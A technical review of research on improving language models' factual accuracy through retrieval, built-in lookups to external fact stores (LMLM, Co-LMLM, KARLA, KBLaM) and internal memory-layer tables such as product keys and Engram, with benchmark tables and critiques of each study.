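| 77.8B | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23% | 2.9× |

The gain from retrieval fell from 11.9 percentage points to 5.5 as models grew, and its equivalent in compute fell too. But retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every size, so on this test the larger models gained fewer points because they had fewer errors to fix.

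The gain was nearly as large after the researchers removed documents that overlapped with MMLU, so copied test questions do not explain it. The gain also goes beyond factual recall. Retrieval was equivalent to a larger increase in compute in science and mathematics than in the humanities, perhaps because the passages also help the model work through a problem.

### Where the studies agree and why they differ

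Fang and colleagues' results support the finding about reused text. A datastore about the size of the training text the model had seen, without repeats, did about as well on MMLU as the full collection. Shao and colleagues' results support the finding that accuracy gains can require a capable model. Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU with or without retrieval, even at 12 billion parameters, while OLMo models trained on more and better text improved with retrieval. Weak models also benefited on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the model often only has to copy a name from a passage.

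The disagreement over size may come from the ranges tested. Up to 3 billion parameters, larger models gained more accuracy from retrieval, but from 6.4 billion upwards they gained less. A very small model may be unable to use a retrieved passage, while a very large one can often answer correctly without one. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where mid-sized models tended to gain most from a larger datastore.

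The constant 23% may not hold elsewhere. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), retrieval raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.3% to 55.1% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 68.8% to 71.2%. This cut the smaller model's errors by 13% and the larger one's by 8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, retrieval lowered the 70B model's scores in physics, biology and chemistry.

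Datastore contents probably explain more of the differences than datastore size. When Ning and colleagues expanded their collection from 22 million to 264 million web documents, scores rose mainly because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often. The models' ability to use a passage that contained it barely changed. With the first 22 million documents, the models correctly answered 16–21% of the Natural Questions items they had missed without retrieval, and the next 22 million added another 3–4%. The way software extracts text from a page also matters. Fang and colleagues raised SimpleQA accuracy from 55.4% to 69.0% by replacing a common 2023 copy of Wikipedia with a 2025 one that kept more of the tables and information boxes.

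The benefit also depends on search quality. Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and used the known answer to pick the three most helpful. With those passages, the 8B model averaged 71.2% on three sets of benchmarks. It averaged 63.0% with their best real search, and the 70B model averaged 70.1% without retrieval. The best search method can also change as a collection grows, as *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found with a collection of 511,959 business documents. Singh and colleagues used one search method with no reranker, so their formula may understate what retrieval can do.

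### What retrieval costs

Building a datastore can take little compute compared with training a language model. The embedding model, which turns the passages into vectors, needs about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training a language model. Embedding 1.4 trillion tokens with Shao and colleagues' 177-million-parameter embedding model takes about 1% as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter language model on a trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. Building their largest datastore for the 30-million-parameter language model took 12 times as much compute as training that model, but for the 3-billion-parameter model it took only 24% as much.

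Storage depends on what the datastore holds. Singh and colleagues needed about 4 gigabytes for the compressed vectors and index of a 20-billion-token datastore, and up to 80 gigabytes for its text. The uncompressed vectors for Shao and colleagues' datastore take 12.4 terabytes. Lyu and colleagues filtered out most of the web text and compressed the vectors, which let them search 380 billion words with 456 gigabytes of memory, or 125 gigabytes with one point less accuracy. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, stored a vector for every token, as in kNN-LM, and needed 602 gibibytes to cover about one sixty-fourth of English Wikipedia.

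Retrieval adds computation to every question, mainly because the model has to read the passages. Ning and colleagues estimated that a search takes about 7 million operations, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 6 trillion to read the results and answer. In Singh and colleagues' set-up, adding five 900-token passages to a 128-token question means the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 40 times as much computation to process it. A model with roughly 100 billion parameters could read the question without passages using the same amount of computation. After about 45 million questions, the extra computation would equal the amount used to train the 3-billion-parameter model.

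A small model with retrieval may therefore save training compute and memory without reducing the compute needed per question. Shorter passages reduce the overhead, and this overhead matters less when the model writes a long answer.

### From 3 billion parameters to the leading models

The SimpleQA formula should not be extrapolated to the size of a leading model. At 300 billion parameters, with the same datastore and training ratio, it predicts a perplexity gain about 42 times smaller than at 3 billion. But perplexity and accuracy had already stopped moving together below 3 billion, so even a correct prediction would be weak evidence about errors. The models in that study also had no instruction training, did not reason before answering, and received the results of a single search. The 78-billion-parameter result is a better guide, although it comes from a multiple-choice test.

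The finding most likely to hold as models grow is that they benefit from rereading their training data. Calderon and colleagues often observed models failing to recall facts they had stored, and a search result could supply the missing cue. Reasoning can do this too, and it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, so retrieval may add less to a model that already reasons. It can still help. Fang and colleagues' reranked search raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 71.6% to 77.7%, with written reasoning in both cases.

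The ratio of one datastore token per parameter is less likely to carry over, because it was measured with random web text and mostly on questions about science and common sense. For an obscure fact, the benefit of retrieval depends on whether the datastore contains the right page.

Leading models still make errors that retrieval could fix, as their AA-Omniscience scores show. None of these scaling studies separates wrong answers from declined ones, so they cannot show how retrieval changes the hallucination rate. They also did not test how the gain from retrieval changes with model size on questions about private documents or events after training. A model of any size cannot have memorised those facts, so the need for retrieval does not shrink for such questions as models grow.

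## Can a model learn to look facts up instead of memorising them?

A limited memory language model (LMLM) learns from the start of training to look up names, dates and other specific facts in a knowledge base, so that memorised facts don't conflict with retrieved text. Small LMLMs recall rare facts far better than matched transformers. Their advantage is smaller when the transformer also has retrieval, and on some tests the transformer then does better.

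### The first limited memory language model

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) distinguishes common knowledge from specific knowledge. Knowing that every person has a mother and a birthplace helps a model with any biography, so this belongs in the weights. Knowing that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte helps with very little other text, so this can go in an external store.

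Each entry in the store has an entity, a relation and a value, such as *Frankenstein*, author, Mary Shelley. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents and writes a lookup for each. Smaller models learn from these examples, discard faulty lookups, and annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The 54.6 million facts they extract become the knowledge base.
2. Each lookup goes into the text just before the fact it concerns. "Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley" becomes "Frankenstein was written by [Frankenstein, author → Mary Shelley] Mary Shelley".
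3. The model learns to predict this text, but the training loss leaves out the value that the lookup returned:

   loss = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens), for every token t outside the returned values

4. When the trained model writes a lookup, software finds the most similar entity and relation in the store and inserts the value. It rejects a match with a similarity below 0.6.

Step 3 is the main difference from ordinary training. The model gets no practice at recalling "Mary Shelley" inside the brackets, but it does practise writing the query and later repeating the name, which it can copy from the brackets.

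Zhao and colleagues trained an LMLM with 382 million parameters and a matched baseline on the same Wikipedia text. On FActScore, the biography test, the baseline scored 14.0 and the LMLM 31.9. Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0. The LMLM's biographies contained about as many facts as the baseline's, so its higher score didn't come from writing less. However, Llama 2 relied on memorised facts, while the LMLM had a store extracted from Wikipedia, which FActScore also uses for grading.

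A comparison with ordinary retrieval gave mixed results. With 355 million parameters, an LMLM scored 23.9 on FActScore and a transformer with retrieved Wikipedia articles scored 20.1. On T-REx, where the model completes a sentence with a missing fact, the transformer with retrieval scored 75.8% and the LMLM scored 58.7%. Without retrieval, that transformer's scores are the same as those of OpenAI's released GPT-2, so it was probably not the matched baseline, which scored much higher on T-REx.

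### How Co-LMLM queries its store

The first LMLM can store only facts that fit the entity-relation-value format, and it must word every query to resemble a stored entry. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its store holds short pieces of text, which the model queries with a vector.

To prepare the training text, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the facts in 60,000 documents and write a question that each fact answers. They then trained two small models, one to find facts and the other to write questions, and used them to annotate the remaining documents. In "Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley", the fact is "Mary Shelley" and the question could be "Who wrote Frankenstein?" A special FACT token goes before each fact and a closing token after it.

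Training combines two losses. The next-token loss again excludes the returned value but includes the opening FACT token, so that the model learns when to look something up.

The contrastive loss trains the query. The model reads the document and produces a vector f at the FACT token, known as its hidden state. It also reads the question separately and produces a vector q at the end. Training raises the similarity between f and its own question and lowers the similarity between f and the other questions in the batch:

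contrastive loss = −log [ exp(f·q / 0.07) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ / 0.07) ]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, including the right one. Suppose the batch has two questions, and f has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.6 to the other. The fraction is then 0.95 and the loss is 0.06. If both similarities are 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. A second term matches each question to the right fact in the same way. Feldman and colleagues average the two terms, multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the next-token loss.

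Building the store means running the trained model over the annotated corpus. At every FACT token, the hidden state is saved as a key and the marked text as its value. The questions are no longer needed. Two documents that name the author of *Frankenstein* will have had similar questions in training, so their hidden states should be close together, and one can serve as a query for the other. The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries. A larger store, which adds web pages from the FineWeb-Edu collection, has 2.2 billion.

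When the model writes, each lookup works like this:

1. The model produces a FACT token.
2. The software compares the hidden state at that token with the stored keys.
3. It inserts the text belonging to the closest key, followed by the closing token. If the similarity is below 0.7, it inserts nothing and the model continues from its weights.
4. The model carries on writing, usually by restating the inserted text.

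Forming a query this way takes about 2 milliseconds. A version that wrote its queries in words took 29 and was less accurate on all five factual tests.

### A right lookup and a wrong one

When asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*, the model produced a FACT token before any other word. The store correctly returned "Lisa Unger", and the model repeated the name. It then looked up a description of her and wrote that a contemporary fiction author, Lisa Unger, was the author of *Smoke*.

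When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model again looked up the answer at the right point. This time the store returned "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", a cinematographer, instead of the correct answer, Hossein Shahabi. The model repeated Tannura's name, then described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published in Québec, using further lookups for the details. The search had apparently matched the word "photo" instead of the film.

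Feldman and colleagues sorted the errors in a random sample of 100 answers to PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying fame. The model got 55 right. Of the 45 errors, 32 came from wrong retrievals like the one for *The Photo*. In another 12, the model never looked up what the question asked for. For example, it described the film *Mary's Ankle* by its year, genre and director, but never looked up the screenwriter. In the remaining case, the store returned the right answer but the model didn't give it.

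That last figure is encouraging, because ordinary retrieval systems often fail even with the correct passages in the prompt. Repeating a name is easier than finding it in several paragraphs, but the model can repeat a wrong name just as easily. Some of the 32 wrong retrievals also come from faulty questions. At least five books are called *Rage*, and the store returned Bob Woodward, who wrote one of them, when the answer key listed Jonathan Kellerman.

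### Comparisons with ordinary transformers

The main experiment compared a 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM with a matched baseline, both trained mostly on 90 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The Co-LMLM used the Wikipedia store for the factual tests. The PopQA questions were the hardest ones, about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. For retrieval, a keyword search put four 100-word Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

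| System (360M parameters) | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Baseline with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 | not tested |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, lookup forced before answering | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 | not tested |
| Co-LMLM with retrieved passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 | not tested |
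| Co-LMLM, store disabled | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Co-LMLM beat the matched baseline on every test, with its largest gains on obscure facts. Its general language ability did not suffer. The two models averaged 55.1% and 55.0% on five tests of common sense and basic science, but a pair trained only on Wikipedia showed a small loss, from 41.8% to 40.6%.

A larger transformer outperforms Co-LMLM only on well-known facts. SmolLM2-1.7B has almost five times as many parameters as Co-LMLM and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many. Without looking facts up, it scored higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (45.1%) and T-REx (57.2%), but much lower on PopQA (24.0%) and SimpleQA Verified (2.1%).

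Adding retrieval to the baseline raised its score above Co-LMLM's on TriviaQA and far above it on T-REx. On SimpleQA Verified, retrieved passages cut Co-LMLM's lead over the baseline from 20.4 points to 6.4. That remaining lead and the 16.7-point lead on PopQA are the best evidence that building lookups into training helps with rare facts.

The comparison favours each system in some ways. The retrieval system searches before every answer, while Co-LMLM decides when to look something up. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup first, Co-LMLM matched the retrieval system on TriviaQA and extended its lead on the two tests of obscure facts. However, on PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

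However, the retrieval baseline was weak. It had not been trained to use retrieved passages, and it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues got better results with a newer, more complete copy, which suggests that the choice of copy may account for some of Co-LMLM's lead. Their Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval also scored far above 21.7% on the older SimpleQA, though it is a much larger model and the questions are not identical.

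Combining Co-LMLM with retrieval, which Feldman and colleagues recommend, gave the best scores on most tests. Retrieval raised Co-LMLM's score by 12 points on TriviaQA and 32 on T-REx, but by only about 1 on PopQA.

### Did a small model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5?

The abstract of *Co-LMLM* reports that its 360-million-parameter model scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA Verified and about the same as GPT-4o-mini. The scores for those two models come from a public leaderboard. SimpleQA Verified is a closed-book test, but Co-LMLM could look facts up in a store of 240 million. With the store disabled, it answered 0.5% of the questions correctly.

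The result shows that a small model with a large reference work can answer more obscure questions than a much larger model without one. Ordinary retrieval has a similar effect. The off-the-shelf SmolLM2 model of the same size raised its score from 1.4% to 17.9% when it was given retrieved passages. Testing whether Co-LMLM is better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 would require giving Claude the same store or a search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also a 2025 model, well behind the leading models of late 2026.

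Feldman and colleagues also report only the share of questions that Co-LMLM got right, so the leaderboard comparison can't show which model made more false statements. Sonnet 4.5 declined questions more readily than many models of its time, which lowers the number of wrong answers as well as right ones.

### What remains in the weights

Disabling the store is a test of whether the model avoided memorising facts. Without the store, Co-LMLM scored about half as much as the baseline on TriviaQA and 17 points less on T-REx. On PopQA it scored only 1.6 points less, probably because the baseline had memorised few of those rare facts.

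These figures may understate what the weights contain. The researchers stopped the model from producing FACT tokens, so it had to write facts where it would normally have looked them up, which was unfamiliar to it. Even so, it completed a third of the T-REx statements correctly, so the weights do hold some facts. It also scored 16.2 on FActScore, above the baseline's 11.9, which is hard to explain if it had simply learned fewer facts.

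Some facts end up in the weights because the annotation is imperfect. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to check 790 annotations, and 76% were fully correct. In 8.5% of the faulty ones, the question revealed a fact the model was supposed to look up. The annotators also missed 19 of 723 facts, which the model would have trained on as ordinary text.

If the facts are in the store, the size of the model should matter less. Of the versions trained only on Wikipedia, the 135-million-parameter model scored 18.2% on SimpleQA Verified and the 360-million-parameter model scored 21.2%. The smaller model scored very slightly higher on PopQA and FActScore. Allen-Zhu and Li's limit of about two bits per parameter seems to matter little for facts that the store covers. But both models are tiny, and nobody has shown how large an LMLM must be to make the best use of its store.

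### An independent test

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, tested both LMLMs against their own related design. Their models also learn to look things up during pretraining, but they write ordinary search queries and read passages of text, so they work with any search engine and need no special store. The training loss leaves out the passages, much as an LMLM's loss leaves out the returned values.

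Averaged over eight question sets, their 400-million-parameter model did about as well as Co-LMLM when both drew on the same sources, and better when it could search the live web. A 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia scored slightly below the first LMLM overall, although it scored higher on six of the eight sets. It scored lower on PopQA, whose questions come from Wikidata entries with a subject, a relation and a value. The LMLM's store uses the same format, which Ponkshe and colleagues suggest may partly explain the result. A similarity in format may also partly explain Co-LMLM's lead on PopQA, though its store has a freer format.

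They also tested whether a model has to learn to search during pretraining. They trained ordinary transformers with the same amount of compute, then fine-tuned both kinds of model on conversations that included many searches. The models that had searched from the start kept an advantage, mostly at small sizes. When both kinds used the same queries, written by a stronger model, the advantage held at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters but reversed at 3.3 billion. Larger transformers may therefore be able to learn to use search results during fine-tuning, as GPT models did in the comparison with RETRO.

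Another of their experiments points to a possible weakness in LMLMs. They trained one model on evidence that always contained the right value and another on real search results, which often did not. When both were tested with real search results, the model trained on perfect evidence answered 9.7% of open-domain questions and the other answered 12.2%. Like the first model, LMLMs train on lookups that return the correct value. That may be why Co-LMLM repeated the wrong name for the director of *The Photo*, though nobody has tested this.

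### Adding a knowledge base to an existing model

Pretraining a new model is expensive, so other researchers attach a store of facts to an existing one. Crespin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a public knowledge base with 109 million facts about 49 million entities. Their system, KARLA, has a separate token for each of 99 relations, such as author or population. The model produces the relation token and the subject's name, and the software returns the value from YAGO. Because each relation has a fixed token, the model cannot invent one, but adding a new relation requires more training.

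GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs from facts in YAGO, with the queries already included. As in an LMLM, the loss excludes the returned values. One query in ten is made to fail so that the model learns to continue without an answer.

The table compares KARLA with the same Qwen3 models given a prompt that lists YAGO's facts about the subject. The PopQA questions use full Wikipedia titles, which removes ambiguous names like *Rage*, so these scores are not comparable with Co-LMLM's.

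| Qwen3 size | PopQA, KARLA | PopQA, facts in prompt | FActScore, KARLA | FActScore, facts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 78.6 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 1.7B | 79.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| 4B | 80.9 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| 8B | 80.6 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

On PopQA, KARLA leads by 22 to 25 points, and its smallest model easily beats the 8-billion-parameter model without a store, which scored 27.3%. Crespin and colleagues write that on FActScore, KARLA also outperforms putting facts in the prompt, but their figures support this at only one of the four model sizes. KARLA's biographies contained more claims, though, so it was about as accurate over more material.

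Much of KARLA's advantage depends on a short description of each entity that the software adds to the prompt. Without it, accuracy on PopQA fell to between 56% and 67%, and FActScore fell below 40 at every size. Crespin and colleagues argue that the description helps the model choose a sensible query. The description could also contain the answer, as "novel by Mary Shelley" would, and the experiments don't separate these two effects.

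### Reading a knowledge base through attention

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, attach a store without any queries. An encoder turns the name and property in each fact into a key vector, and the value into a value vector. Small trained adapters convert them to the format that the model's attention layers use. Every token in the prompt can then attend to the facts as well as to earlier tokens:

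output = (Σₘ exp(sₘ)uₘ + Σᵢ exp(aᵢ)vᵢ) / (Σₘ exp(sₘ) + Σᵢ exp(aᵢ))

The first sum in each part covers the stored facts, with match scores s and values u. The second is ordinary attention over the text, with match scores a and values v. With 10,000 facts and a short question, the facts would far outweigh the question, so Wang and colleagues scale down the facts' total weight as the store grows, multiplying it by 1/100 at 10,000 facts.

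In KBLaM, the facts don't attend to one another, so computation grows in proportion to the number of facts instead of its square. This allowed Llama 3 8B to use more than 10,000 facts on a single GPU, although its normal context window holds about 8,000 tokens. On invented facts similar to the training data, KBLaM answered about as well as the same model with the facts in its prompt. It did worse on facts from Enron's emails.

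A more basic problem for factual accuracy is that each value becomes a vector of fixed size. This preserves the gist of a description but can lose exact wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it causes trouble with names and numbers, which are the facts language models most often get wrong. Co-LMLM and KARLA avoid this because they return text.

Attending to every fact also takes a lot of computing resources when the store is very large. A successor, *AtlasKV* (2025), needs resources that grow only with the cube root of the number of facts, so a store 1,000 times larger needs about 10 times as much. This is how it aims to handle a billion facts in 20 gigabytes of GPU memory.

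### Exact keys outside an unchanged model

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) change only the software around the model. Their Knowledge Objects are database entries with a subject, a relation, a value and a record of the source. A small model, Claude Haiku, extracts the subject and relation from a question. The software turns these into a key, fetches the one entry with that key and passes it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes the answer.

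Knowledge Objects answered every test question correctly with up to 10,000 invented facts about drugs, and so did ordinary retrieval. Claude was also almost perfect with all the facts in its prompt, up to 7,000 facts, after which they no longer fitted. With 7,000 facts, a question cost $0.57 using the long prompt and $0.002 using Knowledge Objects, so the clearest benefit over a long prompt is lower cost.

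Exact keys helped accuracy when the facts were almost identical, such as a drug's measured effects on two related proteins. In a set of 40 such documents, a vector search ranked the right one first 20% of the time, while a search that also matched keys always did. If two trials measured the same effect and got different results, a key made from only the subject and relation would match both, so the key has to include the trial as well.

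Knowledge Objects also did well on questions that require two facts, such as finding the drug that acts on two given proteins and then its potency. The system answered 15 of 19 correctly, compared with 6 when all 500 facts were put in the prompt instead. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 80% when they were worded unusually, because the small model produced a relation that didn't match the stored key. The experiments used tidy, synthetic facts with one right value each, so they are weak evidence about extracting reliable entries from real documents.

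### Changing and deleting facts

An engineer can correct a fact in an external store by editing its entry, but the edit only helps if the model uses the new value.

Crespin and colleagues tested this by replacing the facts about 400 entities with those of other entities of the same type. For example, Paris might receive London's population and area. Without further training, KARLA gave the new value for 96.1% of 1,072 questions, compared with 87.3% for the same Qwen3 model with the new facts in its prompt. The difference was largest for the most popular entities, where KARLA scored 95.6% and the prompted model 77.8%. A model is most likely to have memorised the facts about these entities, which makes them harder to override with a prompt. Models without a store needed hundreds of training steps to learn the changes.

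This is strong evidence for looking facts up, because it measures the conflict that weakens ordinary retrieval. KARLA started from Qwen3, which had already memorised facts, so reducing the conflict doesn't require pretraining from scratch.

In the two LMLM papers, Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, which has 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The task is to forget 5% of the material and keep the rest. Both groups simply deleted the relevant entries. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting models from models that had never trained on those authors, and performance on the remaining material did not fall. NPO, a leading method that changes the model's weights, damaged some of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

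Real facts would be harder to delete than facts about the invented authors, because the researchers had added those to the store themselves and knew which entries to remove. A fact about a famous person might appear in thousands of entries with different wording, and the software could return any copy that remained. Some of the fact might also be in the model's weights, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their training reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it.

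What the system does after a deletion, or when the store never contained the fact, depends on the design:

| Design | What the store returns | If there is no match |
|---|---|---|
| Co-LMLM | A piece of text from a document | The model answers from its weights |
| KARLA | A value from YAGO | The model answers from its weights |
| KBLaM | A weighted mix of value vectors | The model has learned to refuse |
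| Knowledge Objects | One database entry | The software reports that it found nothing |

The first two designs can therefore still make up an answer when a fact is missing. KARLA at least marks which parts of a text came from YAGO, so software could flag the rest. With an empty knowledge base, its accuracy on PopQA fell to between 18% and 27%, about the same as Qwen3 without a store.

Wang and colleagues trained KBLaM to say when it could not find the information, and tested it on sets of 100 questions, 20 of which had no answer in the store. As the store grew, KBLaM did not fail to refuse more of the unanswerable questions. It began to refuse questions it could have answered, but these refusals increased more slowly than when the same model had all the facts in its prompt.

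Coverage is also the main uncertainty about larger LMLMs. Most of the factual tests concern the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia store covered ordinary web text poorly. Adding the FineWeb-Edu facts made Co-LMLM much better at predicting web pages, but Feldman and colleagues did not report factual accuracy with the larger store. They also have not yet tested how to keep the store working after fine-tuning, which changes the hidden states that serve as its keys. A developer turning Co-LMLM into a chatbot would have to solve that problem or rebuild all 2.2 billion keys.

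## Do learned memory tables inside the model make it more accurate?

A memory layer stores knowledge in a large trained table inside the network, and the model reads only a few rows of it per token. Models with such tables recall more facts than transformers that use the same amount of computation. The gains are large in small models, but in the best-controlled comparison, which used models of 27 billion parameters, the table added only about 2 points on TriviaQA.

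An ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its parameters to process every token. Doubling the layer's size to store more facts therefore doubles its computation per token, even though processing a sentence about *Frankenstein* doesn't require the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A memory layer lets a developer add billions of parameters with almost no change in computation per token.

### Addressing a million rows with 2,000 half-keys

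A memory layer works like attention, except that its keys and values are trained parameters and do not come from the text. The layer turns a token's vector into a query, finds the k keys with the highest match scores, and averages their values, using a softmax of those scores as the weights. With a million keys, finding the best ones would itself be expensive. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, made the search cheap by building each key from two halves:

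1. The layer has two lists of 1,000 half-keys. Any half-key from the first list can pair with any from the second, which gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million full keys, each with its own row of values.
2. The layer cuts a query of 512 numbers into two halves of 256. It compares the first half with the first list and the second half with the second list. These 2,000 half-length comparisons take as much work as 1,000 full ones, instead of a million.
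3. It keeps the k best half-keys from each list. The score of a full key is the sum of its two half-scores, so the layer only has to add up k × k pairs.
4. It reads the rows that belong to the k best pairs.

Suppose k is 2. In the first list, half-keys 17 and 402 score 5 and 4, and in the second, half-keys 950 and 3 score 6 and 2. The four sums are 11, 10, 7 and 6, so the layer reads rows (17, 950) and (402, 950), with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The shortcut finds the same rows as a full search, because if the first half of a key were not among the k best, pairing each of those k with the same second half would give k keys with higher scores.

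In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues used a table of 262,144 rows, and the model read up to 128 of them for each token. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer ran twice as fast as a 24-layer transformer without one, and reached a perplexity of 15.6 on news articles, compared with 16.0 for the 24-layer model. Other researchers tested factual accuracy five years later.

### Memory Layers at Scale

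Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced three feed-forward layers of a Llama-style transformer with memory layers that share one table. Replacing more than about three made the model worse, so memory layers can supplement the feed-forward layers but not fully replace them.

Their baselines included a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model. A mixture of experts has several expert feed-forward networks in each layer and sends each token to only some of them, so it also adds parameters without adding much computation. All the models in the table except Llama 2 have a 1.3-billion-parameter base and were trained on a trillion tokens. The TriviaQA scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

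| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | 1.3B | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory layers, 1 million rows | 3.4B | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million rows | 138.7B | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7B | 25.1 | 64.0 |

At equal computation per token, the largest table nearly doubled the TriviaQA score. That model still scored below Llama 2 7B, which had one-twentieth as many parameters but was trained on twice as much text with ten times the computation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store two bits of knowledge per parameter. Rare facts appear far less often in web text, which may explain why the model recalled few facts for the size of its table.

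The mixture-of-experts baseline was also weak. It scored lower on TriviaQA than the dense model despite having more than twice as many parameters, so beating it by 11 points is less impressive than it looks.

The gains were smaller with a larger base model. Berges and colleagues added a table of 64 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on a trillion tokens. It scored 68.2 on TriviaQA, against 63.6 for the dense model, and 27.1 on Natural Questions, against 25.2. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no table but trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 70.4 and 29.5. The claim in the paper's introduction that memory layers raise factual accuracy by over 100% therefore holds only for the small models. The 8-billion comparison had no mixture-of-experts baseline, so it does not show whether the extra parameters are better used in a table or in more experts.

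### Engram

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made that comparison with a stronger baseline. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced Engram, a table that the model addresses by the last few tokens of the text instead of by a learned query. At each token, it works as follows:

1. The software merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which cuts the vocabulary by 23%.
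2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. For each of these short sequences, eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number) pick out eight rows. Unrelated sequences can land on the same row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. The model joins the 16 rows into one vector e, from which it computes a key k and a value v.
4. It compares the key with h, the token's current vector, which already contains some context from earlier attention layers:

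   gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

Here d is the length of the vectors, norm rescales each vector to a standard size, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −3 gives 0.05.
5. The model multiplies the value by the gate, smooths the result over neighbouring tokens and adds it to h. If the rows don't suit the context, the gate is close to zero and h changes little.

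In "The novel Frankenstein was written by", the lookup at "by" uses only the words "was written by", which could apply to any book. The earlier lookup at the title is more useful because the table can add facts about the novel to the title's vector. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers do this in ordinary transformers. Attention still has to move the author's name from the title to "by".

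Cheng and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between the experts and the table. They tested models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, about a tenth of which are active for any one token. Prediction was best when the table got 20–25% of the inactive parameters. The spare experts provide computation the model needs for reasoning, and the table saves it from having to rebuild common names and phrases layer by layer.

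The main test compared a 27-billion-parameter mixture of experts with a version that had 55 experts per layer instead of 72 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram. Both models were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order and used the same amount of computation per token. A third model had a larger table and therefore more parameters in total.

| Test | Experts only, 27B | Engram, 27B | Engram, 40B |
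|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, famous to obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The table helped reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which no longer need to combine the words "Princess of Wales" into a single name. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the baseline, as if the network had become deeper. Engram also raised accuracy at finding several items hidden in a 32,000-token text from 84.2% to 97.0%, which matters for faithfulness to long documents.

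The gain on PopQA was only 0.2 points, possibly because obscure names take many tokens. In Geva and colleagues' example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea takes four, which is too long for a three-token window. Cheng and colleagues found that adding four-token sequences to a table of fixed size made predictions slightly worse, though they suggest that longer sequences could help in a larger table.

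With the table switched off, the trained model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension. The researchers conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But the model had never run without the table, so it may have failed to recognise names and been unable to reach facts stored elsewhere. Adding the table also raised the TriviaQA score by only 1.9 points, so the experts would probably have stored most of the same facts without it.

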